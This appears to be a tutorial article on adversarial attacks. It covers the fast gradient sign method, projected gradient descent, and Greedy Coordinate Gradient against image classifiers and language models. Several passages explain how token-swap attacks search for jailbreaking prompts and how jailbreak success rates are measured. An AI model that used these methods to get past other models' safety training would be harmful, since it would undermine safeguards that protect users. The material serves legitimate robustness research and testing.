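# Fast and Greedy Adversarial Attacks on Classifiers and Language Models

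## What adversarial attacks are, and what makes one fast or greedy

An adversarial attack changes the input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model gives an output its makers did not intend. The input may be a photograph for an image classifier, a file for a malware detector, or a prompt for a language model. The attacker does not alter the model itself, unlike someone who poisons its training data. The practice is older than deep learning. By 2004 spammers could defeat simple filters by adding innocuous words to their messages. About a decade later Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their co-workers showed that an attacker could calculate damaging changes from a model's gradients, and that for neural networks the changes could be too small for a person to see.

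Researchers have since designed many attacks for speed. In some, the attacker takes one large step in a promising direction. In others, the attacker improves the input through a series of small changes and never undoes any of them. People call both kinds "greedy", but in different senses.

### The attacker's problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong or unintended output. Let $C$ be a classifier, $x$ an image with true label $y$, and $x'$ the altered image. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an untargeted attack succeeds when $C(x') \neq y$, while a targeted attack succeeds only when $C(x') = y^*$, where $y^*$ is a label the attacker chose beforehand. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and *Adversarial Examples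 in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that an untargeted attack may only make a classifier confuse the two. Making it label a dog as an aeroplane is harder and more alarming.

Without some limit the task is trivial, since the attacker could replace the dog with a photograph of an aeroplane. Hence the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. The attacker also needs a measure of progress, and the usual choice is the model's loss, the number that training pushes down and that rises as the model gives less probability to the right label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the problem as

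$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the change and $S$ for the set of changes within the budget. For a targeted attack one puts the target label in place of $y$ and minimises instead. Mądry and colleagues wrap this maximisation inside a minimisation over θ, which describes adversarial training: choose weights for which even the worst allowed change does little harm.

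The loss is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, because a higher loss does not guarantee a wrong label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that no one can usually compute the true maximum loss for a real network, so every practical attack is an approximation. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack may also miss one because its search was poor. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget, is therefore an optimistic estimate of robustness, and weaker attacks make it more optimistic.

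### Measuring the size of a change

Suppose an attacker changes a three-pixel image from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.60, 0.10, 0.90), where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The change is (+0.10, −0.10, +0.10). Its L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, here 0.10. Its L2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01}$, or about 0.17. If the attacker instead brightens only the first pixel, by 0.17, the L2 norm is still about 0.17, but the L∞ norm is now also 0.17. An L2 budget of 0.18 permits both changes, while an L∞ budget of 0.10 permits only the first.

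An L∞ budget of ε confines the altered image to a cube of side 2ε centred on the original, while an L2 budget of ε confines it to a ball of radius ε. The cube's corners are √d times as far from the original as the ball's surface is, where d is the number of coordinates. That factor is about 1.7 for three coordinates and about 55 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images with 3,072 numbers each. A value of ε therefore means little unless the norm is also given.

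Both norms are also used for convenience. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly. For example, a malware author cares whether the altered program still runs, not how many bytes differ. But they consider it almost certain that a model that fails under these limits will also fail under more realistic ones.

### The input gradient

Training and attacking a model both use derivatives of the loss, but with respect to different variables. A training step holds the input fixed, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. These derivatives form the input gradient, which the attacker uses to change the image in a direction that increases the loss.

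Suppose the input gradient at the three-pixel image is (2, −1, 0.5). Brightening the first pixel by 0.01 then raises the loss by about 0.02, and brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by about 0.01. One forward pass (which evaluates the model) and one backward pass (which computes gradients through it) give all the derivatives at once, whether the image has three coordinates or 3,072.

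When an input $x$ changes by $δ$, the gradient $g$ gives a linear estimate of the new loss, $L(x) + g \cdot δ$. This estimate is guaranteed to be accurate only for very small changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for the estimate to be useful for much larger changes, and that tiny changes to thousands of coordinates add up to a large change in the output.

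### Two meanings of greedy

An attacker who trusts the linear estimate can use the whole budget in one step, as the fast gradient sign method does. With an L∞ budget of 0.10, the estimated loss rises most if the attacker brightens the first and third pixels by 0.10 and darkens the second by 0.10, for a predicted increase of 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35. AI Village's tutorial *Gradient Attacks* uses "greedy" to mean guessing the best direction from the gradient, then taking the biggest step the budget allows.

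The attack takes a full step because the gradient itself can be very small. On the tutorial's CIFAR-10 classifier, the input gradients had L2 lengths between 0.000002 and 0.003, while two points in that image space are typically 18 to 40 apart. A step proportional to the gradient hardly moved the image, and the attack mostly failed. Keeping the gradient's direction but fixing the step's length worked much better. However, a one-step attack computes the gradient only once, so the attacker won't see if the loss surface bends on the way to the edge of the budget.

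The other meaning of greedy comes from classical search. The attacker changes the one coordinate that currently looks best, keeps the change, and repeats the process. On the three-pixel image, the attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.10 for a predicted gain of 0.20, recomputes the gradient at the new image, and then chooses the next pixel. Recomputing after each change takes more computation, but it lets the attacker check the estimate during the search. The attacker doesn't plan ahead or deliberately return to an earlier state. The case for this kind of search is much stronger for text than for images, where it is one option among several.

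### Why text pushes attackers towards single changes

Before a language model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token can be represented as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's place and 0 everywhere else. In a vocabulary containing only *good*, *fine*, *dull* and *film*, the word *fine* is (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying this vector by a table of learned numbers selects one row, which is the token's embedding. The rest of the model computes only with embeddings.

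An attacker can brighten a pixel by 0.01 but can't change the word *fine* by 0.01, because a vector like (0, 0.99, 0.01, 0) corresponds to no word. The gradient still exists, since the model's arithmetic works on such a vector, and its four entries roughly estimate how the loss would respond to a move towards each of the four words. But the attacker has to replace one word with another, which is often far too large a change for a linear estimate to be accurate. Swapping twenty tokens at once based on one gradient would add up twenty such errors. Attackers therefore usually use the gradient to pick some promising swaps, run the model on each, and keep the best one, as in Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a widely used attack on language models.

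The price is that single changes can lead into a dead end. Suppose an attacker wants to raise a sentiment classifier's loss on a film review, and may replace two of its words. These are invented values of the loss:

| | Second word kept | Second word replaced |
|---|---|---|
| First word kept | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| First word replaced by A | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| First word replaced by B | 0.8 | 5.0 |

The best single swap is A, which brings the loss to 2.0. Every single swap after that lowers the loss, including switching from A to B, so the search stops. It misses the pair of swaps that gives a loss of 5.0 because each one looks bad on its own.

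Attackers accept this because trying every possible string is infeasible. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) puts the vocabularies of current models at roughly 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. Even with the smaller vocabulary, a string of 20 tokens has 600,000 possible single swaps, and there are more than $10^{89}$ possible strings of that length.

*AdversariaLLM* (Beyer et al., 2025), a toolbox of twelve attacks on language models, includes one that moves the embeddings freely, as if they were pixels, and another that does the same but repeatedly projects the result back onto real tokens. Moving embeddings freely tests the model but produces nothing a user could type. Even a sequence of real tokens can be impossible to type, because a tokeniser may merge characters across the boundary between two pieces of text and so never produce that sequence from any string. Beyer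 and colleagues checked whole conversations for this problem instead of only the altered text, and in 94% of their 3,000 runs of Greedy Coordinate Gradient they found such sequences that earlier tools had missed.

### White-box and black-box access

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute gradients. Access to both the weights and the architecture is called white-box access. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Carlini and colleagues distinguish several degrees of black-box access, depending on whether the model's owner reveals the probability of every label or just the top label, and whether the owner limits the number of queries. An attacker without gradients can estimate them by slightly changing one input coordinate at a time and observing the output, but for a CIFAR-10 image this takes about 3,072 queries to replace one backward pass. The other common approach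 is transfer, in which the attacker builds the adversarial example on a model they control and hopes that it also works on the target.

Most outside attackers have only black-box access, yet researchers prefer white-box tests. Their reasoning comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the system and rely only on the secrecy of a key that is easy to replace. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less, but only if the white-box attack was effective. Some defences distort the gradients without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. A gradient attack may then fail where a cruder method succeeds.

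### Counting the cost

The speed of an image attack is most naturally measured by the number of forward and backward passes it uses. Even so, according to *AttackBench* (2024), developers of new attacks repeatedly reported gains over older ones while using different numbers of passes. The benchmark therefore sets the same maximum number of passes for every attack.

The problem is worse for language models because there is no natural distance to limit. An attacker can usually type almost anything, so a limit on effort has to replace ε. Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort by counting arithmetic operations. For a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $L$ tokens, they estimate that a forward pass takes $2NL$ operations and a backward pass about twice that. With 8 billion parameters and 100 tokens, this gives 1.6 trillion operations forward and 3.2 trillion backward. The count does not depend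 on the hardware, whereas wall-clock time can vary by orders of magnitude with the processor and the number of inputs it handles at once. However, the count does not reflect the time saved by running evaluations in parallel, such as when 128 run side by side instead of in a row.

Queries are the most common unit for an attack's budget and the least consistently defined. Beyer and colleagues count each forward pass as one query. Ehghaghi and colleagues set their budget in refinement steps, and in their setup a single step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient includes a gradient computation and 128 forward passes to test candidates. With the same nominal budget of ten steps, that attack took 3 to 10 GPU-hours across 200 test requests, while attacks that reworded the prompt without gradients took 0.5 to 1.

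Papers usually headline the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. A success on the first try counts the same as one on the tenth, and the rate depends heavily on how many tries each method gets. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 0.89 and Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored 0.31. The first method sampled 392 responses per request and kept the highest-scoring one, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient got only one response. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1 - (1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries. Because the two scores measure success over different numbers of tries, the comparison does not establish which method is better.

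The judge, the person or program that decides what counts as success, can affect an attack's measured success rate as much as the number of tries does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models. One attack scored 96.0% under a judge that only checked for stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% under a judge that graded whether the response was specific and convincing. Many of the apparent successes only restated the request.

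Researchers disagree about whether a model is safer when attacking it takes more work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that if two defences are equally robust, nothing is gained when breaking one takes ten seconds instead of one. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply, in effect, that security engineers have always rated systems by the work needed to break them, and that requiring enough work deters real attackers. Both can be right. The 2018 argument concerns whether adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget, and slowing the search does not remove them. Extra work matters when it is large compared with what an attacker would gain, but nine more seconds is too little to matter.

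Researchers want fast attacks for testing models at scale and for generating training data. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion, so testers have to search for failures deliberately, and a faster search can cover many more inputs and models. In adversarial training, a model learns from adversarial examples that researchers must regenerate as its weights change. For a set of 60,000 images, a hundred passes through the data require six million attacks. Szegedy's group had found their examples by running L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, repeatedly for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues judged that this took too much computation for extensive experiments, and their own method needed one gradient per example.

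## The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted the smallest change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. With $r$ for the change, $f$ for the classifier and $l$ for the wanted label, their problem was to

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

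The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in the valid range. The condition on the label is hard to optimise directly, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no slope to follow. They therefore minimised $c|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r, l)$, where the constant $c$ weights the size of the change. If $c$ is too large, the optimiser barely alters the image and the label stays the same, and if it is too small, the label changes but the image moves further than it had to. So the attacker tries a series of values of $c$ and runs L-BFGS afresh for each. If each run needs 20 gradients and the attacker tries ten values, one image takes 200 forward and backward passes.

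The search worked on every network and image tested. On one small network for MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused that network no errors. The direction of the change evidently mattered far more than its size, and a single gradient supplies a direction. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore fixed the size in advance, rather than searching for the smallest change, and looked for the change of that size that would raise the loss most.

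### Deriving the step

Let $g$ be the input gradient. The linear estimate of the loss after a change $δ$ is $L(x) + g \cdot δ$, and since $L(x)$ is fixed, the attacker only has to maximise

$$g \cdot δ = g_1δ_1 + g_2δ_2 + \dots + g_dδ_d$$

within the budget.

An L∞ budget limits each coordinate separately, so a change to one pixel leaves just as much room for the others. The attacker can maximise each term alone by setting $δ_i$ to +ε where $g_i$ is positive and to −ε where it is negative. Each coordinate then adds $ε|g_i|$, which gives

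$$δ = ε \cdot \text{sign}(g), \qquad \text{predicted gain} = ε\|g\|_1,$$

where $\|g\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. This is the fast gradient sign method.

Under an L2 budget the coordinates compete for one total length. The dot product equals $\|g\|_2\|δ\|_2\cosθ$, where θ is the angle between the two vectors, so the best change points exactly along the gradient and uses the full length:

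$$δ = ε \cdot \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{predicted gain} = ε\|g\|_2.$$

Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, credit this version to Miyato and co-workers. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give a general rule that covers both results. Under an Lp budget, the predicted gain is $ε\|g\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

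For the three-pixel gradient (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.10, the sign step had a predicted gain of 0.35. The L2 step is (0.087, −0.044, 0.022), with a predicted gain of 0.23. But the sign step has an L2 length of 0.17, and an L2 step of that length would gain 0.40. So for a given L2 length, the gradient's own direction is better. The sign step does better at the same ε because an L∞ budget allows it to go further. In AI Village's demonstration on CIFAR-10, the sign step was the most effective of the attacks at matching values of ε, but it moves an image about 55 times as far as the L2 step does there, so the demonstration doesn't show which direction is better.

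The attack uses a forward pass and a backward pass to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It multiplies the signs of the gradient by ε, adds the result to the image and clips any pixel outside the valid range. A targeted attack uses the gradient of the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Akhtar and Mian describe a variant by Kurakin and co-workers that targets the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability, since a random target may be similar to the true label, for example, another breed of dog when the image shows a dog.

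### A thousand small changes

Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. Its score $s$ is the sum of each input times its weight, and it gives the right class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If the score is +2, the probability is 0.88. The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by ε = 0.05 and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Together, the 1,000 changes reduce it by 5, so the score falls to −3 and the probability to 0.05.

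If the attacker chooses the 1,000 signs at random, about half the changes lower the score and half raise it, so they mostly cancel. The total change has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √1,000, or about 0.16. To change the label, the total would have to be more than twelve times that large.

The linear estimate of the loss is poor in this example, even though the classifier is linear. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the right class's probability, the attack raises it from 0.13 to 3.05, while the linear estimate is only 0.72. The attack is still the best possible within the budget because it uses only the signs of the gradient, which stay the same throughout the step. This is why Goodfellow and colleagues call the method exact for logistic regression, the kind of classifier used here.

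The example also shows why adding ε times the raw gradient usually fails. The step shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. With this loss, the gradient for each input has size $(1-p) \times 0.1$, where $p$ is the probability of the right class. At $p$ = 0.88 that is about 0.012, so a raw step with ε = 0.05 changes each input by 0.0006 and lowers the score by only 0.06. At a score of +10, the same step would lower it by about 0.00002.

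A single larger multiplier wouldn't work for every image, because gradients vary too much in length. In the AI Village demonstration, moving an image by a length of 1 would require multiplying the longest gradient by about 330 and the shortest by 500,000. A multiplier that suits one image would barely move another, or would push it far outside the valid range. Normalising the gradient or taking its signs removes this dependence on length.

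### The 2014 results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the sign step on several kinds of undefended classifiers. "Confidence" in the table is the average probability the model assigned to its wrong answers.

| Model | Data | ε | Error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
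| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The softmax classifier is a linear model with one score per digit. A maxout network is built from units that each output the largest of several linear functions. An RBF network responds strongly only near particular points in the input space.

The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the change is plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that each pixel roughly records ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget is on a different scale because preprocessing had given the pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5.

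In the paper's best-known example, a sign step with ε = 0.007 changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph of a panda. The change to the photograph was too small to see. That ε corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to real numbers.

They also tested two possible defenses. One was averaging the outputs of several networks, in case their individual flaws cancelled out. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had a 91.1% error rate when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted only one member. The other was generative training, in which a model learns what the data look like as well as how to label them. The generative model they tried had a 97.5% error rate under attack.

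### Is linearity the cause?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, a sign step moves its score by $εmn$. This change grows with $n$, even though no single input changes by more than ε. Deep networks aren't linear overall, but their designers favour nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. One such part is the ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Szegedy and colleagues had tentatively compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which are so rare that a random draw never finds one, yet lie close to every point. Adversarial examples would then sit in tiny pockets, which a highly nonlinear network might create.

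The paper offers evidence besides the attack's success. As ε increased steadily along the sign direction for one digit, the maxout network's scores were piecewise linear in ε, and the wrong labels held over wide ranges of ε rather than in small pockets. The RBF network, the least linear of the four, made many mistakes but had almost no confidence in them. On examples made on the maxout network, the softmax classifier and the maxout network gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time when both were wrong, against 54.3% for the RBF and maxout networks. Such agreement is expected if networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier, but this doesn't explain every shared mistake, as the paper notes.

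Theorists later proved a version of the claim for networks with random weights. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) scales the weights so that an input with d coordinates and length √d produces an output of size about 1. The gradient also has length about 1, so a gradient step of roughly that length should change the output's sign if the gradient stays nearly constant along the way. It does, because the curvature is only of order 1/√d, apart from logarithmic factors. When d is 10,000, for example, a change of length about 1 is enough to flip the output's sign for an input of length 100. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to a wider range of units. Both papers concern untrained networks, though, and training might add or remove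 vulnerability.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the formula $εmn$ to account for weights that shrink as $n$ grows. Designers usually start a network with weights proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, to keep the signals between layers at a steady size. The score then moves in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. In the 1,000-input example, such weights would average about 0.03 instead of 0.1, and the same sign step would lower the score by only 1.6, too little to change the label. With 100,000 inputs, it would lower the score by about 16. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this $\sqrt{n}$ growth holds for many standard architectures before training. In their experiments, it persisted after training but faded under stronger regularisation, which penalises sensitivity to the input.

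Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected the argument from dimension. They point out that if you add inputs but keep the same distributions of weights and pixels, the score on the original image also grows in proportion to $n$, so the attacker gains no relative advantage. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling either classifier on 99% of the digits required a root-mean-square pixel change of about 0.16.

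The two findings are compatible. The weights of a trained linear classifier align with real differences between 3s and 7s, so enlarging the image strengthens both that signal and the attack. Random weights don't align with those differences, so the signal stays the same size while the attack grows. Vulnerability therefore depends on how well the weights match the useful differences in the data, as well as on dimension.

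Tanay and Griffin also showed that linearity is not enough to produce adversarial examples, by building a dataset on which a linear classifier has none. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was all black for one class and all white for the other. The trained classifier did not use the left half. Changing an image along the classifier's gradient turned a black right half grey and then white, so the image had begun to look like the other class by the time the label changed.

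### Tilted boundaries and brittle features

Their own explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible images. Suppose two classes have first coordinates near +1 and −1, while the second coordinate always lies within 0.001 of zero. One classifier uses the score $x_1$, and another uses $x_1 + 100x_2$. On real data, $100x_2$ is never larger than 0.1, so both classifiers are perfect. But an attacker can change the second classifier's output by moving $x_2$ by 0.02, while changing the first's requires moving $x_1$ by about 1. The second classifier's boundary is tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin calculated that, for normally distributed data with a millionth as much variance in one direction as in the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° would change only 0.2% of the labels.

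Tilting explains how an accurate classifier's boundary can lie close to nearly every image. It also explains why random noise is harmless, since in many dimensions noise rarely points towards the boundary. In experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation allowed the boundary to tilt as it overfitted the training data, and stronger regularisation reduced the tilt. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

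Overfitting doesn't easily explain transfer, however. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST. Examples made for one network, enlarged to a distortion of 0.1, caused a 43% error rate in the other, while random noise of the same size caused 2.7%. If each network had only overfitted its own half, we wouldn't expect them to share so many mistakes.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the networks learn some of the same real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With the two classes labelled $y$ = +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after the attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. Suppose a feature averages +0.3 on class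 +1 and −0.3 on class −1, so the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is 0.3. If the attacker can shift the feature by 0.1, the worst-case average is still 0.2. If the attacker can shift it by 0.5, the worst-case average is −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will learn both robust and non-robust features.

To test this, they chose a new label for each training image and changed the image slightly until a standard network gave it that label. Then they relabelled the image to match, so a picture that a person would still clearly see as a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%.

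In a harder version, every class received one fixed wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labeled as cats. A network that learned from the visible animals would then call every dog in the test set a cat. The trained network still scored 43.7% on the test set, compared with 95.3% for normal training, so the tiny changes to the training images must have carried information that is useful on ordinary images.

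On this account, adversarial examples transfer because different networks find the same brittle but useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, and examples from the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those images. They also built a training set restricted to features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on it produced a network with some robustness. The linearity hypothesis doesn't predict that result, since the experiment changed the data and not how linear the network was.

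Brittle features probably don't explain all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit these features, and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful brittle features are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Defending against attacks on a feature also doesn't always reduce accuracy. Using a mathematical model of linear classifiers, *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) found that training could protect some directions without reducing accuracy,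 while protecting others involved a trade-off.

The explanations overlap, because a tilted linear boundary may well depend on a brittle feature. But only linearity explains why a single step is so often enough. A nearby boundary can still curve away from the gradient direction, and an attacker would then have to search for it.

### Where one step goes wrong

The fast gradient sign method uses the full ε even when a smaller change would work. In the 1,000-input example, a change of just over 0.02 per input would have flipped the label, but the attack used 0.05. An attacker can reuse the same gradient and test smaller values of ε with forward passes alone. This finds the smallest change that succeeds in that direction, though a smaller one may succeed in another direction. The method also changes each pixel by the same amount, regardless of how much the pixel matters. With a gradient of (2,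 −1, 0.001) and ε = 0.10, it changes the third pixel as much as the first, although changing the third adds only 0.0001 to the predicted gain.

The method fails more seriously when the loss is curved. Suppose that moving one pixel by $δ$ changes the loss by $δ - 15δ^2$. The gradient at the starting point is 1, so if the loss were linear, a sign step with ε = 0.10 would raise it by 0.10. The step actually lowers the loss by 0.05. A move of 0.033 would have raised it by about 0.017, but the full step overshoots that point.

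Bubeck and colleagues bound the error of the linear approximation. If the gradient changes by at most 20% of its original length anywhere within the step's reach, the actual effect of a step along the gradient differs from the predicted effect by at most 20%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the linear term dominated in their experiments, although this is not guaranteed for a step of finite size. Akhtar and Mian report that Kurakin and colleagues measured error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for ε from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Making ε sixteen times as large added very few errors, which would be surprising if the loss kept rising linearly.

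Some networks trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method resist its single step but still fail against several smaller ones. A low error rate under this method is therefore weak evidence of robustness without a test against an attack that recomputes the gradient at each step, such as projected gradient descent.

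## Projected gradient descent

When a full sign step overshoots, the obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the basic iterative method:

$$X_{N+1} = \text{Clip}_{X,ε}\{X_N + α \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_X J(X_N, y))\}$$

Here $X$ is the original image, $X_N$ is the image after $N$ steps, $J$ is the loss and α is the step size. Clipping limits each pixel's total change to ε and keeps its value in the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the 0–255 scale and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. A pixel that keeps moving in one direction therefore reaches the ε limit with a few steps to spare.

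### The algorithm

Mądry and colleagues described the same procedure as projected gradient descent, or PGD, and started it from a random point. The attacker climbs the loss, but climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative, hence the name. Under an L∞ budget the attack runs as follows:

1. Add a random change within the budget to the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
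3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $K$ steps are done.

Projecting means moving to the nearest permitted point. For an L∞ budget, this is the clipping that Kurakin and colleagues used. If a pixel started at 0.50, has reached 0.63 and may change by at most 0.10, projection moves it back to 0.60. For an L2 budget, the attacker scales down the change in every coordinate by the same factor, so a change of length 0.30 under a budget of 0.20 becomes two-thirds as large in each coordinate.

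Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, so running $K$ steps from each of $R$ random starting points needs $K \times R$ of each. The most computationally intensive attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST used 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. It needed 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes per image, compared with one of each for the fast gradient sign method.

Suppose that changing a single pixel by $d$ gives a loss of $J(d) = 4d - 5d^2$, that the budget is 1, and that the attacker starts at $d = 0$. The slope there is 4, so a single full step goes to $d = 1$, where the loss is −1, lower than the starting loss of 0. With steps of 0.25, the attacker first reaches $d = 0.25$, where the loss is 0.69 and the slope is still positive, and then $d = 0.5$, where the loss is 0.75. The slope at 0.5 is −1, so the next step goes back to 0.25, and the attack then alternates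 between the two points. The highest possible loss is 0.8, at $d = 0.4$. Steps of 0.1 would reach it exactly, but would need four gradients, while steps of 0.25 reach $d = 0.5$ with two.

Kurakin and colleagues compared the one-step and iterative methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 classifier. The one-step method had barely begun to lower accuracy further at ε = 32. Accuracy then fell slowly and neared zero only as ε approached 128, where the change is so large that people can't recognise the images either. The iterative method lowered accuracy more at every ε below 48, with changes that left the images recognisable.

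### Does it find the worst case?

Like any hill-climbing method, PGD may stop at a local maximum where the loss is still low. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the budget would be, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would find much higher losses, so a network trained to resist PGD should resist all such attacks.

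Restarts are worth the extra computation even when the final losses are concentrated, because a small difference in loss can still determine whether the network misclassifies an input. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD, accuracy was 95.6% under the one-step attack and 93.2% under 40 steps from one starting point. It fell to 90.4% with 40 steps from each of 20 starting points, and to 89.3% with 100 steps from each.

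Their CIFAR-10 results show how misleading a one-step test can be. They trained a standard network and one with ten times as many filters per layer, each in three ways: on ordinary images, on one-step adversarial examples, and on PGD examples made with 7 steps of size 2. The table gives accuracy on the 10,000 test images at ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. In the column "Random + one step", the attacker made a small random change before the sign step.

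| Network and training | Unaltered | One step | Random + one step | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, one-step examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard, PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, one-step examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
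| Wide, PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on one-step examples classified images altered by that attack more accurately than unaltered ones. Mądry and colleagues call this label leaking and attribute it to the narrow range of changes that the one-step attack produces, which a network can learn to recognise. A seven-step attack reduced both networks' accuracy to zero. Later work on one-step training used the term catastrophic overfitting for a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks.

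Training on PGD examples was the only method that left more than negligible accuracy under PGD, but it lowered the wide network's accuracy on unaltered images by 8 points. Adding a random change before a single-step attack strengthened the attack on normally trained networks and weakened it on PGD-trained ones. The loss of a PGD-trained network is probably closer to linear within the budget. If so, the best single step starts from the original image, and a random start only wastes some of the budget.

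### Transfer and momentum

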